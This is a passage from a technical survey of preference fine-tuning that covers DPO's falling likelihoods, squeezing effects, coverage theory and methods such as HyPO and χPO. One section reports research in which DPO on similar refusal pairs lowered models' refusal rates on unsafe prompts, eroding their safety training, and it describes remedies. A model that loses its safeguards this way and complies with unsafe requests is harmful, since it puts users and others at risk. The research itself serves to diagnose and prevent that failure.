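which is never positive. Any training that changes the policy must lower this average. Even the preferred responses may lose. If DPO reaches π* exactly in the covered case, the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses falls by 1.0 and that of the rejected ones by 2.3. The reason is that more than half of the preferred responses are mediocre ones that happened to win, and π* moves their probability to B. A falling likelihood of preferred responses is therefore compatible with a perfect result.

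Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO lowered the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses when they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, DPO raised the likelihood of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones. In both experiments, the gap between the two likelihoods grew more under DPO than under Pref-FT. They attribute the different results to the larger model and to UltraFeedback's more distinct pairs, which may set a GPT-4 response against one from GPT-3.5. These two explanations are hard to separate because the experiments changed the model and the data together.

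They also varied the number of prompts in a small simulated problem, where the reference policy wrote both responses. With few prompts, IPO made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but with many prompts it made both less likely. Tajwar and colleagues explain this by the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity. The formula above fits that explanation. A model can memorise a few pairs and raise their preferred responses, but over a large set the average has to fall. In the Pythia experiment, however, Pref-FT increased both likelihoods on held-out prompts. This could not happen on average if the responses were exact samples from the starting policy, so they probably came from a somewhat different distribution. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours likely words, would be enough to explain the increase.

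### Where the probability goes

Falling likelihoods do harm when the probability moves to bad responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the likelihood of preferred responses. They describe it as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

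The simplest experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment" trains a model on a single prompt that asks whether it agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained, which is harmless. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. These figures are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs. Earlier papers attributed such falls to limited model capacity, multiple training examples or the preceding round of SFT. This experiment shows that the preferred answer's probability can fall without multiple examples, and it also fell in models that had skipped the SFT round.

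A language model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the two token vectors. Anything the two tokens have in common, including much of their negative meaning, cancels out.

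Suppose token vectors have two coordinates, one for negation and one for how natural the token is as a short reply. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). The difference "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but only the score of "Yes" rises. If the model began with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", the probability of "No" would start to fall.

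For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They sum the hidden embeddings along each response, giving H_w for the preferred response and H_l for the rejected one, and compute H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖². The score has the same form as the condition under which the preferred response became less likely in the two-parameter example, where g_l·g_w had to exceed ‖g_w‖². They then trained models on 512-pair subsets of UltraFeedback at five levels of the score. Subsets with higher scores always produced larger drops in the likelihood of preferred responses, and those with the lowest scores produced increases. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict the drops, so pairs that look different can still cause displacement.

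Another mechanism comes from how probabilities are rescaled. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) studies how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. It expresses the change as a product of three factors: how strongly the loss pushes each logit, how similar the network's gradients are for the two inputs, and an adjustment that keeps the probabilities summing to one. From this it derives a "squeezing effect", which explains why DPO on data from another source can make even the desired responses less likely if training runs too long. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates the three-factor framework for the first token of a response.

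The four-response example shows the squeeze. A gradient step of size 1 that only pushes down C lowers C's logit by 0.91 and raises each other logit by that response's current probability, so the most likely response gets the largest increase.

| Response | Before | After pushing down C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.007 |

A gains more probability than C loses, and both B and D become less likely. If B or D was the best response, the step made the policy worse.

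A full DPO update on this small list would not have the same effect, because it also pushes up a preferred response with equal weight, which cancels the boosts to the other logits. In a language model, the boosts cancel only until the two responses diverge. After that, the model predicts each token of the rejected response in a context that never occurs in the preferred response. In those contexts, the update only pushes the rejected token down, and the most likely continuation gains the most.

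DPO's shrinking weight should limit the damage, but it may shrink too slowly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, traces the squeeze to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. The DPO weight often fails to suppress the large, noisy gradient from these responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links the squeeze to falling likelihoods for both the chosen and rejected responses and to a stronger tendency to repeat phrases.

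### A safety failure and three remedies

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had each model they were about to train generate two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts. They used a judge model to rank refusals above compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model ranked them. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Much of the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a similar one, and some of that probability went to answers that complied.

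The most common remedy is to add an SFT term, −α · log π(y_w), to the DPO loss. This raises c₁ without changing c₂, so a large enough α keeps the probability of the preferred response from falling. It prevented the drop in refusals. However, the table for the two-parameter model shows that the term slows the growth of the gap, and stops it altogether if α is too large. The term also restores part of the pull towards the source of the data, which is undesirable if that source is a weaker model.

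In this experiment, filtering the data raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low scores, so the filter mostly kept pairs that showed the difference the developers cared about. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a major drawback when the aim is broader than refusal.

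The remaining option is to use different preference pairs from the start. DPO did not lower refusals when Razin and colleagues trained on responses written by a varied set of models and labelled by people. All of these safety results come from 2024 and from models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. They also come from a setting where near-identical preferences dominated the data. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's good record on ordinary instruction-following data suggests that displacement is often benign there.

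### Is contrastive training mode-seeking?

Tajwar and colleagues propose a more general reason for the advantage of contrastive and on-policy methods. They call these methods mode-seeking because the methods quickly concentrate probability on some of the high-reward responses. SFT is mode-covering because it trains the model to raise the probability of all the responses in its target distribution.

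The argument starts with reinforcement learning. Write J(π) for the penalised objective. Substituting the expression for r from the derivation of DPO gives an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also states:

β log Z − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Maximising J is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence to π* (Lemma 6.1 in Tajwar et al.), whereas weighted SFT minimises a forward KL divergence to its own target.

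The textbook difference between forward and reverse KL appears when a model is too simple to match its target. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact case in which the target mixes several distributions that do not overlap and the model can copy only one of them. Copying a component with share s gives a reverse KL of −log s, so copying the largest component minimizes reverse KL, with no direct penalty for omitting the rest. Forward KL is infinite whichever component the model copies.

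Large language models are flexible enough that this case may not apply, and Tajwar and colleagues do not rely on it. They consider a policy with an independent logit for each response, which can match the target under either divergence, and ask how fast it moves. Let p be the current policy and q the target. After one step with learning rate η, their Lemma 6.4 gives the change in log p(y), up to a constant that is the same for all responses:

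- forward KL: η · (q(y) − p(y)),
- reverse KL: η · p(y) · [log(q(y)/p(y)) + KL(p ‖ q)].

Theorem 6.5 compares the two updates under certain conditions. If two responses are equally likely now but have different target probabilities, reverse KL separates them faster. If two responses have the same target but different current probabilities, reverse KL changes the probability of the more likely one more, raising it when the target is well above both current probabilities and lowering it when the target is well below them.

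The conditions matter a great deal, because the reverse-KL update contains the factor p(y) and is therefore slow for rare responses. For two responses with the same current probability p and targets q₁ > q₂, Lemma 6.4 implies that reverse KL separates them faster only if

p > (q₁ − q₂)/log(q₁/q₂).

With targets of 0.5 and 0.1, p has to exceed 0.25. The four-response example shows the same dependence on coverage. Starting from π_ref with π* as the target, the first step changes the log of the best response's probability relative to A's by these amounts, per unit of learning rate:

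| Update | Covered case (B against A) | Tail case (D against A) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| Reverse KL | 1.56 | 0.06 |

Reverse KL is somewhat faster than forward KL when the best response is already common, but almost nine times slower when it is rare. The comparison favors forward KL because it assumes access to samples from π*, which few supervised methods have. It still shows that mode-seeking alone cannot explain why contrastive training helps most in the tail. In this example, Pref-FT does worse than DPO in the tail because its target gives D so little probability.

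The theory also applies less directly to DPO than to reinforcement learning. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that offline contrastive methods do not minimise a reverse KL. They call these methods mode-seeking because the probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to whatever is already most likely under the current policy. This is close to the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland treat as a fault. The shift helps if the most likely response is good, but does harm if it is mediocre.

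Later work disputes that the direction of the divergence is what makes policies concentrate. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this depends mainly on the rewards, the reference policy and β, which together fix the optimal policy. For any two responses,

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

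If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by only 0.1, setting β = 0.001 makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other. A policy that matches this target perfectly will almost always produce the better response, whichever divergence the training minimises. The formula also gives the value of β at which two responses become equally likely. For A and D in the tail case, this is 2/log 60 ≈ 0.49, so A is still slightly more likely than D at β = 0.5.

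*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising expected reward. In its account, the reward term pushes the policy towards collapse, and the KL penalty only counteracts that push. The proposed fix divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that without a KL penalty the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

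These objections mostly concern the policy at the end of training, whereas Theorem 6.5 concerns the path towards it, so both can be right. Tajwar and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early to avoid overfitting, in which case the path affects the result. The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also allows the divergence a larger role than the first version did. It states that the choice of penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises.

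DPO shares the optimum π*, under which two responses with equal rewards have the same probability ratio as under π_ref, whatever the value of β. If B and D were equally good, B would start 30 times as likely as D and remain so after training, even with unlimited pairs. The policy could still earn nearly the full reward, but it would rarely produce D. GX-Chen and colleagues alter the rewards above a chosen threshold so that all sufficiently good responses have the same probability in the new target. They report better quality and diversity in both language models and models that generate chemical structures.

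## Coverage: definitions and guarantees

DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning when the preference data has full coverage, but no real dataset compares every possible response. Theorists have therefore tried to work out how much coverage each method needs and what can go wrong when the data has less.

### Two conditions that share a name

Researchers use "coverage" for two conditions. The model condition is that the reference policy, π_ref, produces the reward optimum fairly often. The data condition is that the preference pairs contain the optimum and overlap with what π_ref generates. The two conditions are equivalent when π_ref generates the pairs. Otherwise, either can hold without the other, and Tajwar and colleagues varied them separately in controlled experiments.

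In the tail case of the four-response example, suppose a teacher writes the data and produces D 90% of the time. Best-of-8 on the model's own samples would still usually miss D, but the model would easily learn to produce D through SFT on the teacher's responses.

In the covered case, suppose the data come from a model that writes only A and C. Both have reward 0, so the preference labels are random, and neither SFT nor DPO can learn from these pairs that B is best. But the model being trained already writes B 30% of the time, so best-of-8 sampling with a good reward model would usually find it.

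Overlap between the data and π_ref also matters for DPO because the loss constrains only the responses in the pairs. If those responses look nothing like what the model usually writes, the loss has little direct control over the model's usual behaviour.

### Three coverage coefficients

The theory measures coverage with the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Suppose a learner estimates rewards from responses sampled from π_ref, and its average error on those responses is small. If a new policy π produces some response 36 times as often as π_ref does, the error on that response counts 36 times as much in π's average. Definitions of coverage differ in which policies must satisfy a bound on this ratio.

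- Global coverage: for every policy π, the largest value of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses is at most C_glo. Since a policy may put all its probability on one response, C_glo is at least 1 divided by the smallest probability that π_ref gives to anything.
- Local or KL-ball coverage: the ratio is at most C_ε for every policy whose KL divergence from π_ref, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is at most ε.
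- Single-policy coverage: the bound has to hold only for one target policy, usually π*. Some theorems replace the largest ratio with its average under that policy, C^π = E_π[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

For the four-response example, the coefficients are as follows.

| Coefficient | Covered case (B best) | Tail case (D best) |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 100 | 100 |
| Local, with KL at most 1 | 36 | 36 |
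| Single-policy, largest ratio for π* | 3.2 | 36 |
| Single-policy, average ratio for π* | 3.1 | 13 |

The global and local coefficients are the same in both cases because they do not depend on the rewards. Only the single-policy coefficients depend on where the optimum lies. In the covered case, π* raises the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.959, a factor of about 3.2. In the tail case, it raises the probability of D from 0.01 to 0.355, a factor of about 36.

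All of these ratios have π_ref in the denominator because most theorems assume that π_ref generated the data. If the data come from another distribution μ, the denominator should be μ instead. For example, if the teacher that generates D 90% of the time splits the other 10% among A, B and C in the same proportions as π_ref, the largest ratio for π* in the tail case falls from 36 to 6.4. If the data contain only A and C, this ratio is infinite in both cases.

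For real text, the global coverage constant over individual responses is too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, so at least one has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less under π_ref, and C_glo is at least 10⁴⁷⁰. Local coverage is a weaker requirement, but a small KL divergence does not guarantee small ratios. *The Importance of Online Data* points out that the ratio for a response with probability π(y) can be as large as e^(ε/π(y)). For example, a policy that writes a particular response 5% of the time could be several hundred million times as likely as π_ref to write it and still have a KL divergence below 1. The paper therefore has to assume that C_ε is reasonably small.

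### DPO needs coverage of bad responses too

DPO can fail even when the data cover the best response well. In a counterexample with three responses, π_ref gives y₁ and y₂ probability 0.5 each and y₃ probability 0. The reward is 1 for y₁ and 0 for y₂, and β = 0.5. The optimal policy then gives the three responses probabilities 0.88, 0.12 and 0.

A policy with probabilities 0.088, 0.012 and 0.9 has the same ratio between y₁ and y₂ as the optimal policy. Every pair in the data compares only those two responses, so the DPO loss is also the same. The pairs therefore provide no way to distinguish the optimal policy from one that answers y₃ 90% of the time, even though single-policy coverage is excellent (the largest ratio for π* is below 2).

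Proposition 4.1 in *The Importance of Online Data* shows this even when DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, matches the true reward on covered responses to within a mean squared error of ε_dpo. This assumption favours DPO, because ordinary preference data only reveal differences between rewards. The proof sets the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ too low by √ε_dpo, which multiplies their probabilities by e^(−√ε_dpo/β). For a mean squared error of 0.01 and β = 0.5, that factor is about 0.82, and the missing 18% goes to y₃.

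Because π_ref never writes y₃, the KL divergence of this policy is infinite and its penalised objective is −∞. This may overstate the problem. The paper assumes bounded rewards, so the infinity comes entirely from the penalty, and language models in practice give every response some probability, however small. If π_ref gave y₃ a probability of one in a million, the penalty for the policy that writes it 90% of the time would be about 6. The main danger is that y₃ may be a terrible answer and the data would not show it.

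SFT does not have this problem. With the same pairs, Pref-FT fits probabilities of about 0.62, 0.38 and 0. This is well short of the optimum, but putting probability on a response that never appears does not lower the Pref-FT loss. Both methods need good responses in the data, but offline DPO also needs comparisons that rule out the bad ones.

The proposition shows only that the loss permits such a policy, and training may not find it. The paper's synthetic test assigned random rewards to 500 responses, drew 10,000 pairs from half of them, and used DPO to train a policy with no shared features between responses. The average probability of the unseen half rose, which is a little puzzling. If each response has its own logit and all start out equal, plain gradient descent on DPO never changes the logits of unseen responses, and its changes to the other logits can only lower the unseen half's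 average probability. The increase presumably depends on the optimiser or on how the experiment represented the policy.

Very thin coverage can be nearly as bad as none. Suppose π_ref gives a response probability 0.0001 and the implicit reward overestimates it by 10, with no errors anywhere else. The mean squared error is then only 0.0001 × 10² = 0.01. But with β = 0.5, the error multiplies that response's weight by e²⁰, about 485 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 2, the policy would generate that response more than 99.8% of the time. The paper uses a similar construction to prove that the forward KL divergence of a DPO policy can be arbitrarily large.

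Global coverage rules out these failures. The DPO policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward r̂, so it can fall short of π* only through errors in r̂:

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) ≤ E[(r(y₁) − r̂(y₁)) − (r(y₂) − r̂(y₂))],

where J is the penalised objective, y₁ is a draw from π* and y₂ a draw from π_DPO. The data control the error only for pairs drawn from π_ref. Each draw can increase the average squared error by a factor of at most C_glo, so the two together increase it by at most C_glo². Taking the square root gives Theorem 4.1:

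J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O(C_glo · √ε_dpo).

The derivation also shows that coverage of π* alone is not enough, because one of the two responses comes from the policy DPO produces, whose outputs are not known in advance. In the four-response example, where C_glo is 100, a typical reward error of 0.01 gives a bound of about 1 before constants, which is half the reward range.

### What sampling from the policy changes

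Online reinforcement learning can start from the same preference pairs. It fits a separate reward model to them, then repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and measures the KL penalty on those samples. If the policy starts generating y₃, the measured penalty rises immediately.

Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′. Lemma 4.1 in *The Importance of Online Data* states that the resulting policy then satisfies

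KL(π_RL ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

The reason is simple. On the estimated objective, the trained policy must do at least as well as π_ref, which pays no penalty. Its estimated reward can exceed that of π_ref by at most 2R′, so its penalty cannot exceed 2R′ either. The trained policy therefore lies in a KL ball around π_ref, and local coverage is sufficient. With ε = 2R′/β and a mean squared reward error of ε_reward, Theorem 4.2 gives

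J(π*) − J(π_RL) = O(C_ε · √ε_reward).

Since C_ε is never larger than C_glo, this bound is at least as good as DPO's for an equally accurate reward, though it may be no better. In the four-response example, R′ = 2 and β = 0.5 allow a KL divergence of up to 8, but no policy there can exceed log 100 ≈ 4.6. The ball therefore contains every policy, and the local coefficient is 100, the same as the global one. For long responses, where divergences can reach the hundreds, a limit of 8 would exclude many policies.

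The separation between the two methods also depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are bounded. A reward model that gave y₃ an unlimited score would mislead reinforcement learning just as badly. The paper defends the assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. The paper shows that local coverage is sufficient for online methods, but does not show that it is necessary.

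The paper proposes hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds the KL control that DPO lacks. HyPO trains on the usual preference pairs but also samples from the current policy and penalises KL(π ‖ π_ref) on those samples, which need no preference labels or reward model. The paper compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, using two Pythia models and GPT-4 as the judge.

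| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

The larger model's 6-point improvement is well above the variation between the three training runs. But a KL divergence of 49 is still very large for summaries of at most 53 tokens, so the extra penalty slows the drift without stopping it. HyPO also scored below published results for PPO, which the paper takes as a sign that its theory does not fully explain the benefits of online training.

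The results for conversation are harder to interpret because HyPO also penalised long responses in these runs and DPO did not, so some of the difference between them may come from length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which also uses a model as judge, its score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 after DPO but was almost unchanged after HyPO, at 8.09. Training took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO. These experiments date from 2024 and use small models.

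### Finding an optimum that is not in the data

The counterexample assumes that responses are unrelated, so pairs of y₁ and y₂ give no information about y₃. In a language model, responses share parameters. This sharing lets Pref-FT raise the probability of rejected responses, but it also means that training on some pairs can usefully adjust the probabilities of responses that appear in no pair.

Example 6.1 in *The Importance of Online Data* describes each of three responses by two features: (1, 0) for y₁, (½, ½) for y₂ and (0, 1) for y₃. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and so is the logit that the policy gives each response. The data contain only y₁ and y₂. With reward weights of (1, 10), the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, so the best response is the missing one. (The printed example has the weights as (10, 1), which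 would make y₁ the best response and y₃ the worst. The result it describes needs them the other way round.)

With enough pairs, DPO learns that y₂ is better than y₁ by 4.5. Moving from y₁ to y₂ adds half a unit of the second feature and removes half a unit of the first. Moving from y₂ to y₃ makes the same change, so the learned policy implies that y₃ is better than y₂ by 4.5, which is correct. If we set β = 4.5 to keep the numbers simple, the three responses get relative weights of 1, e and e².

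| Response | In the data? | Reward | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | yes | 1 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| y₂ | yes | 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| y₃ | no | 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Likelihood displacement has a good outcome here because both responses in the data become less likely, including the one that is usually preferred, and the probability moves to a better response that was not in any pair.

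Coverage in this setting depends on features. Let Σ be the average of φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ over the data, where φ(y) is the feature vector of response y. The quantity φ(y)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(y) measures how far y lies outside the range of features in the data. If y₁ and y₂ are equally common in the data, this quantity is 2 for each of them and 10 for y₃. The ordinary coverage ratio for y₃ is infinite, but the feature-based version is finite, which is enough for learning. The paper confirmed the effect in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, where the preference pairs came from 50 responses that did not include the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best response more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely.

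The extrapolation is reliable only to the extent that the features predict quality. If y₃ were a terrible answer whose quality did not follow the linear pattern, DPO would still have raised it to 0.67. Similarly, if a dataset shows that two-paragraph answers beat one-paragraph answers, a policy that extrapolates along length may start writing ten paragraphs, though the pairs contain no evidence about whether ten are better than two.

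### A stronger penalty, for guarantees under single-policy coverage

When the data are fixed and nobody can sample more, the most one can reasonably want is a policy about as good as the best one that the data cover well. Offline reinforcement learning gets such guarantees through pessimism, which means treating rewards as low wherever the data leave them uncertain. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to do this, and they replace it with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

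D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E[(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²],

where the average is over responses from π_ref. This divergence has a direct connection to coverage, because the average coverage coefficient C^π equals 1 + 2 · D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref). The penalty therefore rises with the same quantity that determines how far reward errors can grow when the policy moves away from π_ref.

Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), is a small change to DPO. It replaces log z with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref, and clips the difference in this term between the two responses to at most 2R_max, where R_max is the highest possible reward. The logarithm remains because it comes from the KL part of the penalty, which prevents the optimal policy from giving a response zero probability. The derivation of a DPO-style loss breaks down if that can happen.

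The new term matters most for rare responses. With a KL penalty alone, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R_max/β). With the combined penalty, the limit is on the order of 1 + R_max/β. In the four-response example with β = 0.5, the optimal policies compare as follows:

| Penalty | B in the covered case | D in the tail case |
|---|---|---|
| KL only (DPO) | 0.96 | 0.36 |
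| Chi-squared plus KL (χPO) | 0.74 | 0.04 |

At the same β, χPO loses some of the gain on B and almost all of the gain on D. This is a drawback if D is the best response, and a developer would have to lower β to about 0.05 to bring D's probability back to 0.36. χPO helps when the evidence about D is poor. In the sample of 100 pairs, two wins were enough to push DPO's probability for D towards 1, but χPO with R_max = 2 would raise it only to about 0.07.

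Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable β and n preference pairs, the true reward of the χPO policy falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R_max) · √(C^{π*} · log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here Π is the set of policies the model can represent, δ is the allowed probability of failure and V is a bound on the implicit rewards. The only coverage term is C^{π*}, for the comparison policy. For the KL-penalised optima in the earlier table, C^{π*} is 3.1 in the covered case and 13 in the tail case, so the tail case needs about four times as many pairs for the same accuracy. If the data do not contain the optimal response, C^{π*} is infinite for any policy that produces it, and the guarantee applies only to policies that the data cover.

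DPO has no such guarantee. The number of samples it needs grows with the worst coverage coefficient over all policies in Π. Huang and colleagues give an example in which every choice of β makes DPO either overfit to errors in the reward or stay too close to π_ref. They also show that adding an SFT term on samples from π_ref does not fix this unless Π is convex, which it is not for language models. A similar SFT term prevented the fall in refusals in experiments by Razin and colleagues, so such a term can help in practice even though it does not prevent these failures in general.

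The best β for χPO depends on C^{π*}, which nobody knows beforehand, and a β chosen without it gives a bound that grows with C^{π*} instead of its square root. The bound's factor of e^(2R_max) is about 55 even for R_max = 2, although other analyses based on the Bradley-Terry model have the same kind of exponential term. Huang and colleagues also prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for any method if judges' preferences do not come from a hidden reward.

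### Imitation against a preference objective, on the same samples

Unlike the results above, *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024), a separate paper with the same lead author, directly compares SFT with a contrastive method, in a setting called sharpening. A model samples its own responses, scores each by the log-probability it gives the whole response, and trains towards the highest-scoring ones. The reward optimum y*(x) is then the most likely response to the prompt. This reward is odd, since the most likely response may not be a good one, but it lets both methods use the same samples and scores.

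The coverage coefficient in this setting is

C_cov = E[1/π_ref(y*(x) | x)],

averaged over prompts. For an arbitrary reward, the same formula gives 3.3 in the covered case and 100 in the tail case. Hard prompts dominate the average. If half the prompts resemble the covered case and half the tail case, C_cov is about 52.

Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample responses and look up their probabilities needs a total number of samples roughly proportional to C_cov/ε² to learn the optimal response on all but a fraction ε of prompts. SFT on best-of-N samples matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, with N proportional to C_cov/ε, provided the model can represent the best-of-N distribution. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε of prompts can have 1/π_ref(y*) above C_cov/ε, so drawing that many samples per prompt produces the optimal response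 on nearly all the others.

The contrastive method in the comparison is a variant of DPO that draws two responses per prompt and fits the difference in β log(π/π_ref) to the known difference in reward. Its guarantee is weaker in two ways. It requires a bound on the average coverage ratio for every policy in Π, which is generally larger than C_cov. It also requires the optimum to be at least 1 + γ times as likely as any other response, and the number of samples grows as 1/γ², a factor of 100 when γ = 0.1. Best-of-N doesn't need this margin because it selects the optimum whenever it is among the samples, even if another response is almost as likely. These are upper bounds, though, and Huang and colleagues say that the one for the DPO variant may be pessimistic.

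This is consistent with the tail case, where DPO gave D a far higher probability than best-of-8 did, because that comparison fixed N at eight and allowed unlimited prompts. In the sharpening analysis, N grows as coverage gets worse, so best-of-N is no longer limited to an eightfold increase in probability, and the methods are compared by the total number of samples they need. Best-of-N draws hundreds of samples for each of a few prompts, while the DPO variant draws two for each of many, but both need enough samples for the rare response to appear.

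Exploration can remove the dependence on C_cov. Huang and colleagues analyse XPO, an online version of DPO with a bonus for trying new responses. The bonus is in effect the SFT term with its sign reversed, so it pushes the policy away from what it already writes. The number of samples XPO needs depends on a measure of how much the learner can infer about untried responses from those it has tried. If each response has d known features and the logits are linear in them, this measure grows roughly in proportion to d, while C_cov can grow exponentially with d. Best-of-N fine-tuning can then need exponentially many samples where XPO needs a number polynomial in d.

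This advantage, like the good outcome in Example 6.1, comes from features that carry information from one response to another. Without them, exploration has to try responses one by one, and in the worst case its requirement is as large as the coverage term it replaced. XPO still needs the margin. Huang and colleagues describe the linear example as stylised, and their training experiments used only the SFT method.

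In those experiments, each model was fine-tuned on the most likely of 50 responses sampled per prompt. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini and 9% for Mistral-7B, relative to the original model's greedy output, which takes the most likely token at each step. On GSM8K, a set of elementary school math problems, Phi-3.5-Mini gained only 2%. These are relative gains at the best checkpoint during training, so they somewhat overstate the improvement. Coverage of correct answers also seems to have been good before fine-tuning, since most of the models tested produced a correct answer to most prompts within 50 samples.

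### Where the reference policy's coverage comes from

A model's coverage at the start of preference fine-tuning comes from earlier training. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies how next-token prediction produces this coverage. Developers usually judge pre-training by cross-entropy, the average of −log π(y) over held-out text, but cross-entropy can be a poor guide to how well a model will do after further training.

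Two models can have nearly the same cross-entropy but very different success rates under best-of-N sampling. Suppose one model gives the correct response a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, while another gives it 0.5 on 80% of prompts and one in a billion on the rest. Their cross-entropies on the correct responses are 4.6 and 4.7, yet best-of-8 sampling would include a correct response on about 8% of prompts for the first model and 80% for the second. The second model's cross-entropy is high because the loss keeps rising as the probability of a correct response approaches zero, even when that probability is already too small to affect best-of-8 sampling noticeably.

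*The Coverage Principle* finds that next-token prediction implicitly favours models with good coverage, and that coverage generalizes faster than cross-entropy, without a spurious dependence on response length. It also proposes ways to improve coverage, including different rules for choosing checkpoints and normalising gradients. According to the paper, probability on high-quality responses is necessary and sufficient for post-training and best-of-N sampling to succeed. It is not sufficient for every method, because offline DPO can still fail in the three-response counterexample, where the reference policy produces the best answer half the time. XPO can also succeed without good initial coverage, but only when the responses share enough structure for it to exploit.

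## Controlled experiments with the reward optimum inside and outside the likely region

In an ordinary preference dataset, nobody knows what the best response is or how often the model would write it. Tajwar and colleagues therefore built tasks in which they placed the reward optimum either where the reference policy often samples or where it rarely does. They then trained with supervised and contrastive methods on a fixed set of responses.

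They varied the coverage conditions on both the model and the data. Three language-model tasks, all based on response length, cover three of the four combinations.

| | Data overlap well with π_ref | Data overlap poorly with π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum in π_ref's likely region | Mode Length | not run |
| Optimum outside that region | Min Length | Skew Length |

Before these tasks, they ran a smaller experiment in which the reward was known exactly.

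### A small problem with a known reward

This experiment is a bandit problem, meaning that the policy gives one response to a prompt and immediately receives a reward. The prompt is a single token and the response is ten tokens, all from a vocabulary of 100. If we number the tokens from 0 to 99, each token a in the response earns one of two rewards, depending on the version of the task:

R₁(a) = exp(−((a − 70)/10)²) or R₂(a) = exp(−((a − 20)/10)²).

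The reward for a response is the average over its ten tokens, so the maximum is 1. The reference policy draws tokens from a heavy-tailed distribution centred near token 15. R₂ therefore peaks close to the centre and R₁ peaks far out in the tail. The two functions have the same shape, so switching between them changes only the location of the optimum.

According to the published formulas, token 20 is about eight times as likely as token 70 under the reference policy. If the ten tokens are independent, a response made entirely of 20s is about a billion times as likely as one made entirely of 70s.

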